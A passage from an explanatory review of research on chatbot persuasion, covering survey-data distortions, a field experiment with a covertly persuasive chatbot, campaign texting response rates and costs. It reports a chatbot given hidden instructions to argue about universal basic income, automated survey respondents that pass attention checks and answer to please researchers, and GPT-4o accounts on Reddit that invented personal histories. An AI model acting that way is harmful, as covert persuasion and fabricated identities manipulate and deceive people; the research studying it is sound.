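The calculation misses anyone who carelessly picks the same point on the scale twice. Still, random clicking is unlikely to have hidden a large American effect. Even if 11% of Canadians had answered at random, removing them would raise the 10-point gap between opposing chatbots only to about 11.

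Carelessness can do more damage to comparisons between groups. Suppose most people in a sample rarely use AI, but careless participants answer the question about AI use at random. Many of them will look like heavy users, and because they ignored the conversation, heavy users will seem harder to persuade than they are.

### Answers written by AI

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of people recruited on an online platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. That figure includes anyone who had done so even once, so it isn't the share of answers that AI wrote.

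Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* that about 30% of crowd workers used AI to summarize a text when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use AI and making it less convenient, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Summarizing is an unusually tempting task to hand over to AI, so the share may be lower in a conversation about politics. Both estimates use data from before 2026 and may be out of date.

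AI persuasion researchers have taken similar precautions. Liu, Salvi and colleagues told participants that they would exclude anyone who used AI tools or searched the web. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues disabled copy and paste.

When participants use AI to take part in a study, the consequences depend on which part they delegate. If someone asks an AI to polish the explanation of their starting opinion, the study's chatbot may tailor its arguments to views they don't quite hold, but they can still read its replies and change their mind. If they let an AI carry on the whole conversation and then report their final opinion themselves, they may not have read any of the arguments. In that case, they would look engaged in the transcript but their opinion would hardly change, so the measured effect would shrink, as it does with careless answers.

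#### When nobody is there to persuade

A program could also complete the entire survey, as Sean Westwood (2025) warned in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*. Westwood's automated respondent kept a consistent identity, remembered its earlier answers and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could infer what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly.

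This showed that such respondents are possible, not that they are common, and estimates of how often people use AI for written answers don't count them. If they make up a share *q* of a sample, the measured effect becomes:

$$\text{measured effect} = (1 - q) \times \text{effect on people} + q \times \text{shift in the programs' answers}$$

This table shows invented cases in which a conversation moves real people by 8 points.

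| Share of automated respondents | If their answers don't shift | If their answers shift by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 12.4 |

The direction of the error depends on the program. A program that keeps to an assigned identity may report the same opinion before and after the conversation, while one that changes its answers in response to a good argument, or to match the result the researchers seem to want, could shift a great deal. In that case, the experiment would partly measure how one language model responds to another, which provides no information about voters.

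Screening out careless people may increase the share of automated respondents. Suppose 5% of those who start a study are automated and all of them pass the writing test, while a fifth of the real people fail it. The automated share rises to about 6%. A follow-up may not expose them. If a program starts afresh from its original identity a month later, it will give its original answers again, which looks just like persuasion wearing off.

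### Adding the distortions together

The evidence on these distortions is uneven. Some of it comes from experiments with persuasive chatbots, but much comes from other kinds of survey.

| Distortion | Likely error in the panel's effect | Measured in AI persuasion studies | Borrowed from other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with surveys | Too small | AI's influence faded during a quiz; its lead over humans held in first sessions | Smaller effects when people repeat the same tasks |
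| Demand | Usually too large | Warnings, payments, donations and follow-ups | Telling people the hypothesis didn't change results |
| Carelessness | Too small | Dropout checks and exclusions | How often professional respondents rush |
| AI-written conversations | Too small | Precautions, but no estimate of the effect | Rates of AI use in written tasks |
| Automated respondents | Either | No estimate | A demonstration that they can pass attention checks |

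Errors in opposite directions can offset each other. Suppose a conversation would move attentive newcomers by 8 points. Familiarity with surveys cuts this by a tenth, to 7.2, and demand effects add 2, making 9.2. If 8% of the sample is careless and shows no shift, and 3% is automated and shifts by 20 points, the measured effect is 0.89 × 9.2 + 0.03 × 20, or about 8.8. This is close to the true 8 points despite these errors.

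All of those inputs are invented, and the real ones could add up to a larger error. The evidence is best for demand effects, which are unlikely to explain most of the measured persuasion, because facts, better persuaders and real money all made a difference that politeness alone wouldn't predict. Automated respondents are the most uncertain source of error, because their number and behaviour are unknown and could change quickly.

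Comparisons between countries are more vulnerable to careless answers than any single average is. If a conversation moves attentive people by 10 points in two countries, but 5% of one panel and 25% of the other answer carelessly, the measured effects will be 9.5 and 7.5 points. Researchers could easily mistake that gap for a cultural difference. They can guard against this by using the same attention checks in each language before the conversation and reporting how many people fail them in each country.

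## Paid attention in a study and ordinary use of chatbots

People may follow an argument about tax policy closely when a researcher pays them to take part in a study, but ignore the same argument when it arrives as a text message. In panel experiments, nearly everyone assigned to a persuasive conversation completes it. Only 3% to 4% of participants in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* left after assignment. A campaign has to get people to start a conversation and then stay in it. A company that wanted to influence the users of its own chatbot would have to find a natural way to raise the subject.

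If chatbots persuade less in daily life than on Prolific, the people or the setting could explain the difference. Researchers can separate the two by changing the setting while keeping the people the same.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues did this in the summer and autumn of 2026. For the main experiment, they recruited from state voter files instead of a panel, e-mailing 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand (4,423 people) completed the first survey and joined. Those who entered the main experiment were more Democratic than registered voters in the three states (52% compared with 39%) and more likely to have voted in 2024 (83% compared with 72%).

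Participants used a chatbot platform that the researchers had built to resemble products such as ChatGPT, with a choice between the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 active users entered the main experiment. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
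- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The hidden instructions limited the chatbot to raising UBI once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so even in this study they were not using the chatbot quite as they ordinarily would.

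The table shows how far each approach moved people towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95% intervals in brackets. The second row is based on whether people supported a UBI of $1,500 a month.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, in SDs | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Position on the $1,500 proposal, in pp | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

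The covert effect was significant in a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the intended direction, but its interval reaches zero. No effect was detectable in any of the seven weekly surveys. The top of the interval, 3.7 percentage points, is only about a fifth of the open effect, though a shift of that size would still matter in a close vote.

In the open conversation, people moved by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. The closest British figure is 15.2 points, for people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. Large effects therefore also occur among people recruited through voter files.

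### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Universal basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert chatbot group's conversations, and 60% of the group had at least one such conversation in the eight weeks. Only a third had done so after five weeks, so the researchers added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page.

In some of these conversations, the chatbot mentioned UBI without clearly arguing its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had received at least one real argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on people who received the arguments:

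$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ SD}$$

This calculation assumes that the instructions had no effect on anyone else. About half the group never received the arguments, which accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Those who did receive them moved about a fifth as far as people in an open conversation, which accounts for the remaining factor of five. This last factor is uncertain, because the interval for the effect on recipients runs from 0 to 0.14 SD.

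One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. Sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of participants expected to give the chatbot the most openings, based on their earlier conversations, had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third expected to give the fewest. They were no more persuaded.

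Timing also makes the gap look larger. The researchers measured the open effect immediately, whereas a participant might have read the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. If the open effect faded over a month as GPT-4o's did in the British study, it would fall to 0.13 to 0.15 SD, which is twice the covert effect on recipients instead of five times. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

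One analysis fits this explanation. About a quarter of participants had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those who received the arguments was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. But participants' own chatbot use determined whether they were in this group, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

An earlier test on the platform suggests that hiding the aim is not the main obstacle. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and instructions to give the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD (0.10 to 0.24), and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. That is about five times the covert effect on UBI. The participants were largely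 the same, but in the July test everyone had a reason to discuss the subject. The comparison is rough because the two subjects differ.

### The people and the setting compared

Before launching the platform, Velez and colleagues tested both models on 1,000 people from Prolific, who each had one conversation about either UBI or an unrelated topic. This test and the field experiment together cover three of the four combinations of people and setting.

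| Participants | One open conversation | Covert persuasion during everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific members | 0.56 SD with DeepSeek, 0.82 SD with Claude | Not tested |
| Voters recruited by e-mail | 0.36 SD | 0.034 SD |

In the second row, changing how the chatbot delivered its arguments cut the effect to about a tenth. Panel results could therefore differ greatly from real life even if panel members were just like everyone else.

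The first column compares different people in a similar setting. The voters moved about a third less than Prolific members who talked with DeepSeek, and less than half as far as those who talked with Claude. This suggests that a panel may exaggerate the effect of a conversation, though much less than the difference in setting does.

But the comparison between Prolific members and e-mail recruits was not randomized, and the two groups' experiences also differed. By the time of their open conversation, the voters had used the platform for about three months and had rated UBI in weekly surveys, which may have made their opinions more settled. A standard deviation may also represent a different number of points in each sample. Both groups had also volunteered for research.

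Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracies. That conclusion is reasonable for a company that quietly changes its chatbot's instructions, but less certain for one that trains a model to be persuasive or steers it towards biased sources, because their experiment tested neither. The researchers expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on more polarized issues, but they studied only one issue in one country.

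A company would also have to consider its users' reactions. People in the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased than the control group did (0.12 SD) and were less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD). Their use didn't detectably fall during the experiment, but they were still earning money for using it then.

### Getting people to start a conversation

A campaign can contact voters directly, so it doesn't need to hide its purpose or wait for an opportunity. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of American campaigns that gave language models approved material and had them text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, but only with people who reply.

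The group Defend Our Courts supported Chris Taylor, a candidate for Wisconsin's supreme court, by using a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio reported how many replied. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, gave his company's figures in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). Researchers at Yale instead ran Facebook advertisements that offered people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese essay summarizing a feature in *Science*, reports their result.

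| Invitation | Number sent or people approached | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisement offering $1 | 8,000 people | 73 exchanged at least two turns | 0.9% |
| Texts to undecided voters in Wisconsin | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 replied | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| E-mails about the paid field experiment | 4.97 million people | 4,423 joined | 0.09% |

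These figures measure different things, since joining a study for three months is a bigger commitment than answering a text. Santalucia's firm also sells the service he describes. He also said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a conversation as long as those in a typical experiment.

In the Canadian and Polish experiments, one chatbot changed the votes of about 5% of people. If the chatbot in Wisconsin had the same effect on the 10,000 people who replied, it would have gained about 500 votes from more than a million people, or less than 0.05% of them.

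The people who reply may also differ from panel members. Some will already support the candidate and others will want an argument, and nobody has measured how much either group's views change. Because the setting affects who takes part, the effect measured on Prolific may not hold even for the small group a campaign reaches.

Campaigns could test whether the chatbot changes votes by randomly assigning people after they reply to the text. Half would talk with the persuasive chatbot, and half with one that only gave voting times and places. About 3,100 of them would need to answer a later survey to give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in their votes. Wisconsin alone produced three times that many replies. Assigning people before they receive the text would require a far larger trial, because the 99% who never reply would dilute the effect.

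Other voters start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude for help with her ballot. Claude recommended the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. No campaign had to win this voter's attention. Such requests are a small share of all use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the 0.51% rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks.

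### What a persuaded voter costs

A low response rate doesn't necessarily make chatbots useless to a campaign, because sending a text is cheap and traditional campaigning is inefficient too. The useful comparison is the cost of each vote gained:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of getting one person into a conversation}}{\text{share of conversations that change a vote}}$$

If a campaign spends $5 to get someone talking and one conversation in ten changes a vote, each persuaded voter costs $50.

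Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports estimates from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a 2026 journal article. Chatbot persuasion was estimated to cost $48 to $75 per voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

The chatbots' cost advantage depends on how strongly voters respond compared with the study participants. If their response is a fifth weaker, the cost rises to between $60 and $94, still below $100. If it is half as strong, the cost rises to between $96 and $150, and chatbots lose nearly all of their advantage. The cost would rise by the same amount if a campaign had to pay twice as much to start each conversation.

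Better models could bring the cost back down. Earlier research had found chatbots no more persuasive than standard campaign methods, but Chen and colleagues found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. But they compared the two in survey experiments, where everyone receives the message. Outside an experiment, people have to choose to type to a chatbot, whereas an advertisement can reach them when they are only half paying attention.

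### From opinions to actions

Campaigns also want people to vote, donate or sign up. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether chatbots can prompt such actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults from Prolific. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that either promoted a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare, or discussed a neutral topic. To sign, they had to enter their name and e-mail address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

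The persuasive chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The effects on attitudes were modest by comparison, with support for the petition rising by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that raised signing most. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised signing by only 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points. Effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of 0.18 across strategies, but with only eight strategies the margin of error runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the two could still be closely related. Still, the low ranking of factual arguments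 is a reason not to assume that a strategy that changes people's reported attitudes will also get them to act.

Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. Getting people's attention could therefore be less of a problem for a campaign that wants action, because its supporters seem more likely than its opponents to answer its messages. This would not help a campaign that needs to win over its opponents.

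Signing a petition is still a small step, and these participants were already at a screen with the form in front of them. The researchers call this "captive attention" and say it may be hard to achieve at scale outside a paid survey. A similar limit applies to the donations in the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The Chinese vaccine trial is stronger evidence on this point because parents used the chatbot in their own time and booked real appointments.

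### Why large effects are hard to see in public life

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argued in September 2026 that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and that this will limit what AI persuasion can achieve for the foreseeable future. On this view, chatbots could out-argue champion debaters without visibly affecting politics.

After the US midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the experimental results do not translate into real-world persuasion. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the Republicans lost heavily and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign targeted voters with a chatbot, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also noted that none of the first five foreign influence operations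 documented by OpenAI scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

Much of this evidence has little bearing on conversations, because the $187 million paid for advertisements and the foreign operations posted on social media. Election results couldn't reveal an effect of the expected size either. If 1.7% of voters reply to a chatbot and 5% of those change their vote, the result shifts by less than 0.1 pp, which is too small to detect with a four-point polling error. The panel findings and the reply rates together predict an effect this small, so the lack of a visible effect doesn't show that the panel findings are wrong.

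Tadepalli also suggested that people willing to take part in such experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The American election experiment is a counterexample, since most of its participants were partisans whom the chatbots barely moved. Having people with such firm opinions on a panel makes the measured effects smaller.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) gave more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and placed AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. Linch's disagreement with more alarming assessments is partly about definitions. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasion, so a chatbot that won every debate in a study could still be a mediocre persuader.

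Against the argument about attention, Huxiu points out that many people already choose to talk with AI about the news, so the conversations that campaigns struggle to start may happen anyway. Velez and colleagues accept that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives, and that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

Linch also describes a test on people who had not joined any study. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts using GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's real users. When OpenAI had paid contractors to rate arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile, so the model did better in public than in a controlled test. However, the two results use different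 measures, and people on this forum have asked strangers to argue with them, which few voters ever do. The accounts also invented personal histories, including one as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, and these lies may explain some of their success.
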